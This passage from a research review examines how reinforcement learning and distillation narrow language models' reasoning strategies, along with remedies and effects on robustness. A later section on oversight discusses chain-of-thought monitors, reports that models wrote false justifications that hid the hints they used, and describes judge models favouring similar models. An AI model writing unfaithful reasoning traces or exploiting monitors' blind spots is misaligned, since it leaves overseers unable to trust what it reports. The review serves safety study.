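| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 / 68.4 | 32.1 / 72.4 | 28.8 / 71.1 | 33.9 / 73.2 |

UCPO had the highest pass@64 for all three models. It lowered pass@1 by two points for the smallest model and by almost nothing for the larger ones. The pass@k reward lowered pass@1 by 5 to 7 points, so the small drop that Walder and Karkhanis found may not hold for other versions of the idea.

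The gains in pass@64 depend on very few problems. Two of the five benchmarks are AIME exams with 30 problems each, so solving one more problem on either adds 0.67 points to the five-benchmark average. Compared with GRPO, UCPO solved three more AIME problems with the smallest model, four more with the distilled 7B model and six more with Qwen2.5-7B. These extra problems account for more than half of the average gain for each model.

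Lochab and colleagues measured variety as the share of equations in a correct solution that did not appear in the model's other correct solutions. The average share rose from 18.2% with GRPO to 21.5% with UCPO, while entropy-based methods mostly left it unchanged or lowered it. This is a measure of surface diversity, however, and in Lee and colleagues' tests, rewarding unusual equations did not preserve strategies.

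ModeBench, which uses programs to identify each solution, is a stricter test. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on its five tasks and found that UCPO and four other methods for preserving variety gave no consistent gain across them. One reason may be that UCPO can only redistribute reinforcement among the solutions in the current group, so a rare solution that doesn't appear there gets none.

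### Rehearsing every solution the model has found

d'Aliberti and colleagues remove this dependence on sampling by giving the training process a memory. When a model first finds a new solution to a training problem, their algorithm stores one example of it and ignores later copies. It keeps up to 16 solutions per problem. At each update, the model trains on new rollouts as usual and also on all the stored solutions to one problem, with the problems taking turns. The loss for this rehearsal is

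L = −(1/|B|) × sum over stored solutions c of log π(e_c | x) / |e_c|

where B is the set of solutions stored for problem x, e_c is the stored text of solution c, and |e_c| is its length in tokens. This is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own past successes. A solution found once counts as much as one found 500 times, and it keeps its influence however improbable it becomes. The feedback loop therefore loses its hold on any solution that has entered the memory.

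The researchers call the method Re:Max when they add it to MaxRL, an algorithm that reinforces a correct answer more strongly if few others in its group are correct, and Re:Dr when they add it to Dr. GRPO. Each control run used the same problems and the same number of new rollouts and updates. It also ran the replay code, but with the effect of the replay loss set to zero. The replay runs used more computation because they processed more stored solutions.

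The table shows the gain from replay for each algorithm after eight passes over the training problems. Each gain is averaged over ModeBench tasks and, in all but one case, over five seeds.

| Model | Added to Dr. GRPO: pass@8 / pairwise diversity | Added to MaxRL: pass@8 / pairwise diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +33.7 points / +0.294 | +30.7 points / +0.300 |
| Falcon3-1B | +44.2 points / +0.271 | +13.3 points / +0.049 |
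| Qwen2.5-3B | +27.9 points / +0.134 | +15.4 points / +0.088 |

Such large gains in pass@8 are surprising for a method meant to preserve variety. Runs on Qwen2.5-7B, with one seed for each of four tasks, suggest that replay may help by preventing performance from collapsing during training. On the equation task MathIR, MaxRL raised pass@8 from 22.7% to 36.5%, but performance then collapsed until none of 4,096 answers was correct. With replay, pass@8 reached 74.4%. On graph colouring, MaxRL peaked at about 70% and ended at 39.6%, while the replay run ended at 81.8%.

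Much of replay's advantage in these runs came from avoiding a breakdown in training. When every rollout in a group fails, MaxRL gets no training signal, whereas replay still supplies correct answers. This benefit doesn't require varied solutions, and on MathIR the replay model kept its accuracy while giving nearly the same solution every time (pairwise diversity was only 0.017). On the ingredient-choosing task, where the untrained model already had a pass@8 of 88%, both runs ended below that level, and replay left slightly less variety than MaxRL alone (0.348 against 0.384).

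To separate the effect of remembering solutions from that of rehearsing them equally, the researchers also tested a version that kept the memory but rehearsed each solution in proportion to how often the model had found it. Equal rehearsal preserved more variety, most clearly in graph colouring (about 0.6 more solutions per problem), Countdown and the ingredient task. Accuracy did not differ overall. Because the two runs differ only in how they weight the solutions, this is good evidence that practising common solutions more often contributes to narrowing. It also shows that correcting the imbalance need not reduce accuracy.

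A related method, which replays past successes at their natural frequency but also differs in other details, produced more diversity than training without replay and less than equal rehearsal. In graph colouring with Qwen2.5-0.5B, pairwise diversity was 0.003 without replay, 0.344 with this method and 0.711 with equal rehearsal. In Countdown, the figures were 0.017, 0.054 and 0.538.

d'Aliberti and colleagues also compared replay with a KL penalty that held the model close to its starting point. Averaged over three tasks, a penalty strong enough to match replay's variety cost accuracy. But on the Python and ingredient tasks, where the starting model's answers were already varied, the penalty did better. As the theory predicts, the starting model's variety limits what a penalty can preserve, whereas replay can keep only solutions that the model has found at least once.

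Extending the method to long reasoning traces would require a way to recognise new strategies. A checker that compares only final answers would treat all correct solutions as the same strategy and store only one. A language model could sort the solutions instead, but Lee and colleagues found that training can exploit such a judge. Replay may be less vulnerable because it doesn't reward novelty. But if the judge mistook a reworded substitution for a new method, the model would rehearse substitution twice as often as geometry.

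### Averaging early and late weights

Fine-tuning has its own loss of coverage, which Dang and colleagues reversed without changing the data or the loss. They used a technique called WiSE-FT, which averages two versions of a model parameter by parameter:

new weights = ½ × early weights + ½ × late weights

In the main experiments, the early weights came from the end of the first pass over the data. With Gemma-2-2B on school word problems, the averaged models scored higher than the late checkpoints on both pass@1 and pass@k, and their scores kept rising as the late checkpoint received more training.

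At every sampling temperature tested, the ordinary checkpoints had lower pass@k than the final averaged model. Raising the temperature made success rates more even across problems, which helps pass@k, but it also made errors more common. Averaging also made success rates more even, while reducing errors.

Even without a perfect checker to pick out the correct answer, the averaged Gemma model did 5 to 7% better than the last checkpoint on MATH500 when a majority vote or a reward model selected the answer. Reinforcement learning that started from the averaged model also reached higher pass@1 with less data than when it started from either an early or a late checkpoint.

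Averaging weights from the third and fifth training passes also improved the larger model trained on R1's traces, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, raising both pass@1 and pass@k on AIME 2024. That run had not lost coverage before averaging, so the improvement doesn't show that distillation had harmed the model.

Averaging preserves the late checkpoint's accuracy, so a model can have that accuracy without narrow coverage. The narrowing probably comes from prolonged training on the same solutions, which Dang and colleagues suggest makes a model overconfident in one answer per problem. They estimated that if one of their small models had never repeated a final answer across samples, its pass@2 would have risen from 57% to 76%. Many of its second attempts must therefore have repeated a wrong first answer.

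This concerns the variety of final answers. The researchers measured the variety of arithmetic steps only in ordinary checkpoints, not averaged ones. Averaging might therefore have made the model give a wider range of guesses on problems that were hard for it, without restoring alternative methods on problems it could already solve.

### More varied traces for distillation

Choosing a student model's training traces differently can also protect its range of strategies. In Zhou and Li's Countdown experiment, training on eight solutions per problem instead of one helped. For long mathematical traces, no program can list the alternatives, so the variety has to come from teacher models.

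Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Stepwise Multi-Teacher Decoding*, combine three teachers within a single trace. Earlier methods usually let each teacher write a complete trace and then kept the best one. In the new method, CoRD, each teacher proposes only the next step. QwQ-32B, which is also one of the teachers, then scores each proposal by how well the reasoning so far predicts the known correct answer:

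score = (product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens)^(1/M)

where M is the number of tokens in the answer. If the answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.6. CoRD keeps the four best partial traces and asks all three teachers to continue each of them, which gives 12 candidates for the next round. Keeping four gives an idea that looks weak at first some chance to prove itself.

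A trace can thus begin with one teacher's idea and continue with another's, which may produce solutions that no single teacher would write. But the score doesn't reward differences among the four surviving traces, so all four could use the same method. It also favours steps that make the answer easy for QwQ-32B to predict, which could work against approaches that this model rarely uses. The final training set has one trace for each of 817 problems, so a student trains on different methods only across different problems.

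The three teachers may also be less independent than they seem. One is a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and Rawat and colleagues' results suggest that QwQ-32B may also be distilled from R1. The third is Phi4-Reasoning-Plus.

Yun and colleagues report that CoRD produces better traces than two other ways of combining teachers, and that its students approach or surpass the teachers. The students were DeepSeek's distilled models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the largest was also used as one of the teachers. These results support CoRD as a way to make good training data, but they don't establish that the students learned more strategies, because a student can become more accurate by carrying out one method better.

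For a small student, a narrower set of traces might be better. Suppose it can carry out method A correctly 90% of the time and method B only 45% of the time. Its accuracy is 90% if it always uses A, but 67.5% if it learns to use both equally often. A alone is still better with four attempts, with a pass@4 of 99.99% compared with 98.9% for the mixture. Learning B helps only if B solves some problems on which A fails, or if the student learns when to use each method.

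A fair test would train two student models on the same problems, with the same number of traces per problem. One student's traces would all use the teacher's most reliable method, and the other's would use several methods. Measuring both accuracy and strategy coverage would show whether the second student's wider range lowered its accuracy.

### Does accuracy require narrower reasoning?

The example of methods A and B shows that accuracy can conflict with keeping a range of strategies when one method is less reliable, because using that method less often raises accuracy but narrows the range. Moving probability between two equally reliable methods does not raise accuracy, so any narrowing between them is a by-product of training.

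The experiments suggest that such by-products are common. In ModeBench, equal rehearsal preserved more solutions than frequency-based rehearsal at about the same accuracy. Weight averaging recovered coverage and improved pass@1. Walder and Karkhanis found that accuracy suffered when they used k = 8 throughout, but not when they switched to k = 1 partway through training. These results are evidence against the idea that improving accuracy inevitably causes narrowing, at least in small models.

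They say less about solution strategies, because most of them measure something else.

| Method | Size of models trained | Evidence about variety |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@K Policy Optimization | 2 to 9 billion parameters | Problems solved within k attempts, and entropy |
| UCPO | 1.5 to 7 billion | Problems solved within 64 attempts, and differences between equations |
| Re:Max and Re:Dr | 0.5 to 3 billion, with single runs at 7 billion | Distinct solutions identified by a program |
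| Weight averaging | 0.5 to 7 billion | Problems solved within k attempts |

Only the replay experiments directly identified different solutions, and these solutions were short answers such as a colouring or an arithmetic expression. In some of the tasks, the same method could produce two different answers. Nobody has yet shown that any of these remedies preserves several strategies in long mathematical reasoning. Researchers could test this with Lee and colleagues' procedure, which sorts an equal number of correct solutions by approach, using a judge that played no part in the training.

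## What narrower reasoning does to robustness

A model that consistently uses one reliable method has fewer ways to go wrong on problems that suit that method. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 with GRPO, strategy coverage fell, but pass@1 on OlympiadBench rose from 15.2% to 27.8% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 19.1% to 37.1% in the 7-billion-parameter one. The trained models are therefore better for anyone who takes a single answer per problem. The narrowing may not have caused these gains, because training can also teach a model to carry out each method more accurately, as Zhou and Li found in Countdown.

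A narrow range of methods could matter more to someone who samples many answers, poses unfamiliar kinds of problem or trains the model further.

### Voting and other repeated attempts

A common way to use several answers is to take a majority vote. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question five times, and each answer has an independent 60% chance of being right. The chance that at least three are right is

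10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 68%

If the five answers always agree, voting adds nothing and the chance stays at 60%.

Losing a method can push a model towards the second case. Suppose one method solves a given problem 80% of the time and another 40%, but nobody knows which is which.

| Five answers | Chance of a correct majority |
|---|---|
| All use one method, picked at random | 63% |
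| Each uses a method picked at random | 68% |
| All use the better method | 94% |

Mixing methods protects against a bad pick, but it is much worse than knowing the right one.

Lee and colleagues tested the difference between the first two rows on real models. They used problems with several workable approaches, had each model write solutions that followed given plans, and drew sets of 16 solutions that covered one, two or four approaches. Because they picked the approaches at random, the average solution was equally good in every set. They chose the final answer by majority vote or by taking the solution that a separate reward model rated highest.

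| Model | Majority vote: one / four approaches | Highest-rated solution: one / four | pass@16: one / four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1 / 64.9 | 67.0 / 72.7 | 81.7 / 86.2 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 45.0 / 57.4 | 46.5 / 54.9 | 69.3 / 77.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2 / 71.6 | 72.6 / 78.8 | 83.9 / 89.2 |

For the Llama model, a vote among four solutions that each used a different approach was about as accurate (45.6%) as a vote among 16 solutions that all used the same approach.

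This is good evidence that variety helps when nobody knows which method suits a problem. It doesn't show that GRPO makes voting less useful, because training presumably favours methods that work well for the model, a situation closer to the third row of the example. The plans also came from GPT-5.2, a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini. When GPT-4o-mini generated the approaches itself, the gain from voting over four approaches instead of one shrank from 6.4 points to 2.4.

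Variety also helps only if the model can carry out the other methods. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-4B to write three solutions in one response. One copy learned from examples with three different methods, and the other from examples that presented one method in three formats. The first copy's solutions were more accurate on OlympiadBench (67.6% against 55.5% on average), although the two copies did about equally well when they wrote a single solution. The advantage was 11.7 points on problems where Qwen3-4B could follow several methods, but only 3.5 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 7.5) on 30 problems whose alternative methods seemed to be beyond the model.

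The share of problems with at least one correct solution differed much less between the copies (69.8% against 65.8%). The first copy's three solutions were therefore usually right or wrong together. A second method may have helped that copy mainly by exposing mistakes in the first method, since the model could read its earlier solutions as it wrote.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar problems

Self-distillation from a teacher copy of the model that sees a correct solution reduces the benefit of repeated attempts. It can also make the student less accurate on new problems, according to *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

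They first looked at how seeing a solution changes a model's writing. They gave DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model 100 mathematics problems that it had solved in one to four of eight attempts. They counted ten words that often signal doubt or a change of direction, such as "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "check". The last column below shows their counts divided by the length of the answers.

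| What the model saw besides the problem | Accuracy | Average tokens | Doubt words per answer | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The model wrote much shorter answers when it could see the full solution, and it also expressed doubt less often per token.

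Kim, Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on either 800 correct answers written without help or 800 correct answers written with the full solution in view. Training on the first set changed little. Training on the second reduced accuracy from 54.8% to 20.2% on AIME 2024 and from 92.2% to 65.5% on MATH500, because it taught the model to write as if it already knew the solution. But the answers in the second set were also much shorter (about 2,000 tokens against 12,000), so this experiment can't show how much of the drop came from expressing less doubt and how much from having fewer tokens to work through the problem.

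Kim, Luo and colleagues next compared SDPO, a form of on-policy self-distillation, with GRPO on about 14,000 mathematics problems. GRPO raised the distilled model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 54.7% to 56.0%. SDPO lowered it by about 40% when the teacher saw full solutions, and by less when the teacher saw solutions without their reasoning traces.

Here SDPO lagged behind GRPO on the training problems as well as on new ones. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar problems is clearer in Qwen3-8B. With a teacher that saw only the shorter solutions, SDPO matched GRPO on the training problems, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling during training.

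With 128 or fewer training problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores, and the model's answers became up to eight times shorter. With 512, SDPO fell behind GRPO even in training. On AIME 2024 and MATH500, smaller training sets led to larger drops in score, and even the largest set left the model below its original score.

This may explain why other researchers had reported that SDPO produced shorter and more accurate solutions than GRPO. Confident, compressed solutions are an advantage when the test problems resemble the training problems. The researchers trained and tested on the same six types of chemistry question, and their programming test reused the 131 training problems.

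To test whether losing expressions of doubt causes the harm, Kim, Luo and colleagues penalised the ten words during GRPO, even in correct answers. Answers became shorter and less accurate, though the drop was smaller than with SDPO. The penalty could also have reduced accuracy by discouraging common words, whatever their meaning. A control run that penalised equally common neutral words would show how much of the drop came from losing expressions of doubt.

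Reducing doubt words does not always hurt accuracy on new problems. GRPO also reduced them in Qwen3-8B, and accuracy stayed roughly stable, so the original model probably used more of them than it needed.

These experiments measure reasoning style, specifically how often a model hesitates and how long it works, rather than the number of solution strategies it uses. Style and strategy can overlap, since a model that never writes "alternatively" is less likely to switch from geometry to calculus partway through a trace, but a change in style doesn't necessarily mean fewer methods. The results show that a change in style can harm accuracy on unfamiliar problems, but not whether losing strategies has the same effect.

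### Sudden collapse during training

In some RLVR runs, accuracy rises for a while and then drops abruptly. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, observed this in Qwen and Phi models trained with GRPO and two related algorithms, and also when they added a penalty for departing from the starting model. They attribute the failure to a loss of strategies.

Their definition of a strategy depends on how training affects a trace, not on its mathematics. For each trace i, let U_i be the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability fastest. A small update on trace j then changes the log-probability of trace i by about

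η × A_j × K_ij, where K_ij = U_i · U_j

Here η is the step size and A_j is the advantage of trace j. If K_ij is positive, reinforcing either of traces i and j also reinforces the other. The two traces belong to the same strategy if K_ij is positive and both respond in nearly the same way to updates on all the other traces.

Huang and colleagues tested whether these groups match ordinary solution methods by having a language model label the methods in correct solutions to MATH-500 problems. Solutions that used the same method reinforced one another much more than solutions that used different methods, where the links were weak or negative. Practising one method could therefore suppress another. In Countdown, by contrast, practice with common starting points seemed to help with rare ones.

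The explanation of collapse combines two theorems. The first states that, under certain assumptions about step size and trace length, training moves nearly all the probability for a problem onto one strategy, as long as accuracy has not collapsed. The second gives a minimum number of usable strategies across a test set, which grows roughly as

2 × N^(P − γ)

where N is the number of problems, P is accuracy and γ is the chance that a strategy for one problem yields the correct answer to another. Huang and colleagues argue that training eventually leaves too few strategies to sustain the accuracy, so the accuracy must fall.

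The second theorem is less restrictive than this suggests, because it counts strategies for different problems separately. With 500 problems, 80% accuracy and γ near zero, the minimum is about 290 strategies. A model with only one strategy for each problem would have 500, which is more than the minimum. The contradiction also depends on an estimate that the mix of strategies hardly changes over the relevant period of training, which is difficult to reconcile with runs in which accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 13.3% to 43.3%.

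Narrow models do not always collapse. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' ModeBench runs on the equation task, the model trained with replay kept its accuracy while giving almost the same solution every time. Huang and colleagues also make an exception for GPQA, a multiple-choice test where wrong reasoning can easily reach a correct option and γ is close to 1.

### A warning signal and a remedy

Huang and colleagues' warning signal, the Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI), measures how similarly a group of G rollouts would change the model:

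MEI = ‖v_1 + … + v_G‖² / (‖v_1‖² + … + ‖v_G‖²)

Each v_i is the gradient of a rollout's log-probability with respect to the model's raw output scores, which takes much less compute than the gradient for all parameters. The index is 1 if the vectors are at right angles and G if they are identical. The alarm threshold is 1.013, three standard deviations above the level in models before RLVR.

In the runs that collapsed, MEI crossed this threshold before accuracy fell, so it is a promising early warning. But it would also rise if a model merely repeated its wording, so a high value doesn't prove that the model has lost solution methods.

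The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, has two parts. Before training, another language model suggests four methods for each problem, and the model being trained tries all of them. Training then applies a penalty that keeps any one method from growing much faster than the others:

penalty = KL(uniform ‖ softmax(z − z_ref))

Here z_i is the average log-probability of the correct traces for method i, and z_ref contains the same averages under the model before RLVR. Suppose one method's log-probability has risen by 2 and the other three have not changed. The softmax gives the first method a share of 71% and the others just under 10% each, so the penalty pushes the first down and the others up. If all four rise equally, the penalty is zero. Because the penalty depends on growth from the reference, a method does not count as rare just because its traces are long.

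| Model and test | Before RLVR | GRPO | GRPO with suggested methods only | Mesh Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2026 | 13.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 62.5 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 13.7 | 38.9 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2026 | 3.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 64.8 | 69.6 | 69.6 | 73.4 |

Mesh Learning beat the best ordinary RLVR method on each test by 2.1 to 13.4 points with Qwen3-4B, 1.6 to 3.4 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 3.3 to 11.5 points with Phi-4-mini. With 128 attempts per problem, its lead on AIME 2026 with Qwen3-4B was 32.6 points. Suggesting methods without the penalty brought little or no benefit.

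It is less clear why the penalty works. Before training, both Qwen models scored 13.7% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many answers must have been unfinished or badly formatted, and the token limits on this test were short (1,024 for Qwen2.5-7B and 4,096 for Qwen3-4B). Some of the gain could therefore come from the models learning to finish within those limits.

A worked example in the paper raises a similar doubt about what collapsed. The problem asks for the eighth term of the sequence that begins 125/9, 25/3, 5, 3. The answer is 243/625. The collapsed model still used a valid formula and correctly reached 273,375/703,125, but made an arithmetic mistake when it simplified this to 9/25. The model trained with Mesh Learning retained two "strategies", using one in three of ten samples and the other in seven. Both apply the same formula and differ only in whether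 they cancel common factors before multiplying, so they would probably count as one approach by Lee and colleagues' definition.

### Toxicity, stereotyping and privacy

Robustness also includes keeping earlier safeguards intact. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned models, which have learned to follow requests but not to reason at length. They grouped the reasoning models by type of training and averaged the results. The toxicity figures are scores from an automatic classifier, and the stereotyping figures are the percentage of responses that a language model judged stereotyped.

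| Training | Toxicity, neutral instructions | Stereotyping, neutral instructions | Stereotyping, instructions that encourage bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 17.7 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| SFT on reasoning traces | 41.9 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 31.4 | 14.4 | 11.2 |
| Distillation from a stronger model | 20.3 | 10.5 | 8.8 |

Distillation barely changed toxicity, while reinforcement learning raised it substantially. Both increased stereotyping. The distilled models did better on privacy. When a prompt contained people's personal details and three examples that encouraged disclosure, the instruction-tuned models leaked the details 96.5% of the time and the distilled models 49.7%.

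DeepSeek's distilled models also learned by SFT on traces, so the training routes are less distinct than their labels imply. The large gap between those two rows must be partly due to the particular models and data. Some comparisons also have an imperfect baseline. For example, Kini and colleagues compared DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but DeepSeek had built the student from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

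Kini and colleagues suggest that the regressions result from drift, which they measure as the KL divergence between each reasoning model and its baseline. On toxicity prompts with neutral instructions, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model drifted slightly further than the one trained by reinforcement learning (357 against 346), although distilled models were less toxic on average. Drift alone therefore doesn't predict which safeguards will weaken, and they call it a diagnostic rather than a cause.

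Drift is also different from narrowing, because a model can move far from its baseline and become more varied. The study doesn't count strategies or measure variety in reasoning, so its results don't show that a narrower range of methods caused toxicity, stereotyping or changes in privacy.

### Demonstrated and inferred costs

Controlled experiments provide evidence for two of the harms. Voting helps less when all the solutions share one randomly chosen approach than when their approaches vary, and training on traces whose writer could already see the solution can lower accuracy on new mathematics problems. The voting result concerns strategies but doesn't involve a model narrowed by training, while the accuracy result involves a trained model but measures style rather than strategy.

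The claim that RLVR makes models fragile by removing strategies is still an inference from these two results combined. The claim that lost strategies cause training to collapse is also an inference, although Mesh Learning's gains make it worth testing.

A direct test would compare models that are equally accurate on familiar problems but differ in the range of strategies they use. The models that d'Aliberti and colleagues trained with equal and with frequency-based rehearsal come close to meeting these conditions. Researchers could give both kinds of model new types of problem, including some on which the most common method fails. If the more varied models did better, that would show that losing strategies makes models less robust.

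## What narrower reasoning does to human and automated oversight

Developers also use reasoning traces to supervise models. A trace can show whether a model cheated on a task, but there are far too many traces for people to read, so other language models, called chain-of-thought monitors, read most of them. Training that makes models reason alike changes the text that monitors read, and it may also make a monitor more like the models it checks.

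*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why traces can reveal what a model is doing. First, a model has to write out its working on hard tasks. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information upward through a fixed number of layers for each token. Only the tokens already written can carry a result from the upper layers back to the lower ones, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the trace. Second, on easier tasks that don't require a trace, a model may still write out its reasoning from habit.

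A shared style mostly affects what a model writes in its trace out of habit. If a model needs the trace as working memory, it must put its intermediate results there, however it phrases them. Otherwise, it writes whatever training has made likely, so if a teacher's traces usually leave out some kind of consideration, all its students may learn to leave it out too.

### Why uniform traces could be easier to check

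The argument for uniformity assumes that readers improve with practice. Someone who has read a thousand traces from one model knows where it usually states its plan and which phrases introduce a serious doubt. If other models write the same way, this experience carries over to them. Unusual traces are also easier to notice when ordinary ones look alike.

Suppose a monitor screens 10,000 traces, ten of which involve harmful behaviour, and flags those that look unusual. Eight of the harmful traces look unusual. If the models share a style, perhaps 2% of the harmless traces do too, causing about 200 false alarms. If the models write in many styles and the figure is 20%, there are about 2,000. A person reviewing the flagged traces would find one harmful trace in every 26 with the shared style, compared with one in every 251 with the varied styles.

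The weakest premise is that harmful traces look unusual. If they look like the others, the monitor flags only 2% of them and has an 82% chance of missing all ten. Traces can also be unusual because the problem is unusual, which is no reason for suspicion.

The effect on oversight also depends on how the models came to share a style. DeepSeek removed hard-to-read traces before training its student models, so distillation can make a group of models both more uniform and more legible. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer does not filter traces for readability. Korbak and colleagues warn that more of this training could make traces drift away from readable language. A model could then lose strategies and also produce traces that are harder to follow.

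A developer could instead reward traces for following a standard style. Korbak and colleagues caution that training the trace directly may make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions, although it might also teach safer reasoning. The same caution applies to RLKD, in which Xu and colleagues reward a student model for matching its teacher's steps.

A readable trace can still omit necessary reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore proposes separate scores for legibility (how easily a person can follow a trace) and for how much of the necessary reasoning the trace contains. For the problem of two numbers that add up to 4, a model could write "I will substitute, which gives a minimum of 8. Let me check. Yes, 8 is right." This is easy to follow but omits the algebra. A language model assigns both scores, so traces in a style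 familiar to that model could score as more legible than people would find them.

### When a familiar style misleads

A distilled student can copy its teacher's phrases without carrying out the reasoning steps that go with them. When R1 writes "let me check", it may then recalculate the result. A student could learn only that this phrase tends to come before a confirmation. If a monitor has learned from R1's traces that checked answers are more reliable, it will overestimate the reliability of the student's answers.

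It is unclear how often student models write checks that have no effect. Liu, Yan and colleagues found a link between teacher sentences and correct answers, which suggests that DeepSeek's students copied more than the teacher's style. But a student can be right more often overall and still write some of these checks.

Experiments with hints show that a plausible trace can leave out what determined the answer. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, describes a test that researchers at Anthropic ran in April 2025. They added hints to test questions and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to.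 The models often wrote false justifications for these answers and did not mention the hints.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have objected to this way of measuring faithfulness because a hint can shape the steps a model writes even if the model never names it. According to Exame, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures, at least for some models. The low percentages are therefore better evidence that traces are incomplete than that they are unrelated to the model's reasoning. They also don't show whether distillation makes traces less faithful, since the test did not compare students with their teachers.

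Korbak and colleagues suggest altering a trace to see whether the final answer changes. Researchers could use this idea to look for checks that don't catch mistakes. They could insert an arithmetic mistake just before a point where the teacher and the student would both normally check their work. If the student wrote "let me check" as often as the teacher but corrected far fewer mistakes, it would have learned the wording of a check better than how to find and fix mistakes.

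### Measuring errors that two models share

The other argument against uniformity is that a monitor may overlook the mistakes it would make itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examine this risk using multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers measure agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce:

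CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. For chance agreement, let a and b be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. If each question has m options, two unrelated models would agree with probability

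a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) / (m − 1)

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of a set of four-option questions and always fully confident. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%. One model answers the questions, and the other checks each answer by solving the question itself and accepting any answer that matches its own.

| How the two models' errors overlap | Observed agreement | CAPA | Wrong answers that the checker accepts |
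|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions, same wrong options | 100% | 1 | All |
| Same questions, different wrong options | 80% | 0.42 | None |
| Unrelated errors | 65.3% | 0 | 1 in 15 |
| Never on the same question | 60% | −0.15 | None |

The checker is equally accurate in every row, but it is useless if it shares all the other model's errors. An older measure, error consistency, would score the top two rows the same, because it records only whether each answer is right or wrong.

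CAPA also depends on confidence. If two identical models assign 80% probability to the correct option on every question and split the rest evenly among the other options, their observed agreement is 65.3% and their CAPA is 0. More confident models can therefore score higher without having more similar preferences. Confidence probably doesn't explain Goel and colleagues' main results, since they report consistent trends with other measures.

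### More capable models, more similar errors

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two broad question sets, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. The models' errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty doesn't seem to account for the trend.

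Mistakes in the answer keys could account for some of it. Suppose 5% of the listed answers are wrong. Accurate models will often give the true answer to these questions, and the test will count their agreement as a shared error. Such cases would make up about half of the recorded errors for a model that scores 90%, but only about a twentieth for a model that scores 50%.

The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which suggests that training after the base-model stage contributes. But instruction tuning covers many kinds of training, and the study did not follow models through any particular stage, so it doesn't show that distillation or RLVR contributes. Leaving out pairs from the same developer removes the most obvious cases of distillation, but a model can also learn from another company's outputs, as Rawat and colleagues' evidence on QwQ-32B and R1 suggests. Training on similar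 web data could also lead unrelated models to make the same mistakes.

CAPA also does not measure how models reason. Two models can misread a question in the same way and make the same error even if one then uses algebra and the other geometry, while two models that both use algebra can make unrelated errors. To connect the results to training, researchers would have to compute CAPA for several base models before and after distillation or RLVR, then compare the change in CAPA with the change in shared strategies.

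### Judges and the models they resemble

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers. Goel and colleagues tested nine judge models on free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. The judges had no answer key, so they had to rely on their own knowledge. The researchers used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

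Language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

Better models also tend to be more similar to a good judge, which inflates the correlation between similarity and scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge, so similarity would account for about 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy didn't explain. Choosing a judge from another company doesn't remove the bias if it makes errors similar to those of the model it is judging.

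Goel and colleagues compare this bias to interviewers preferring candidates like themselves, but it can arise without such a preference. A judge that would give a false answer itself will accept that answer from any model. The bias might be much smaller for a judge that has the correct answer or runs a program's tests, as in RLVR.

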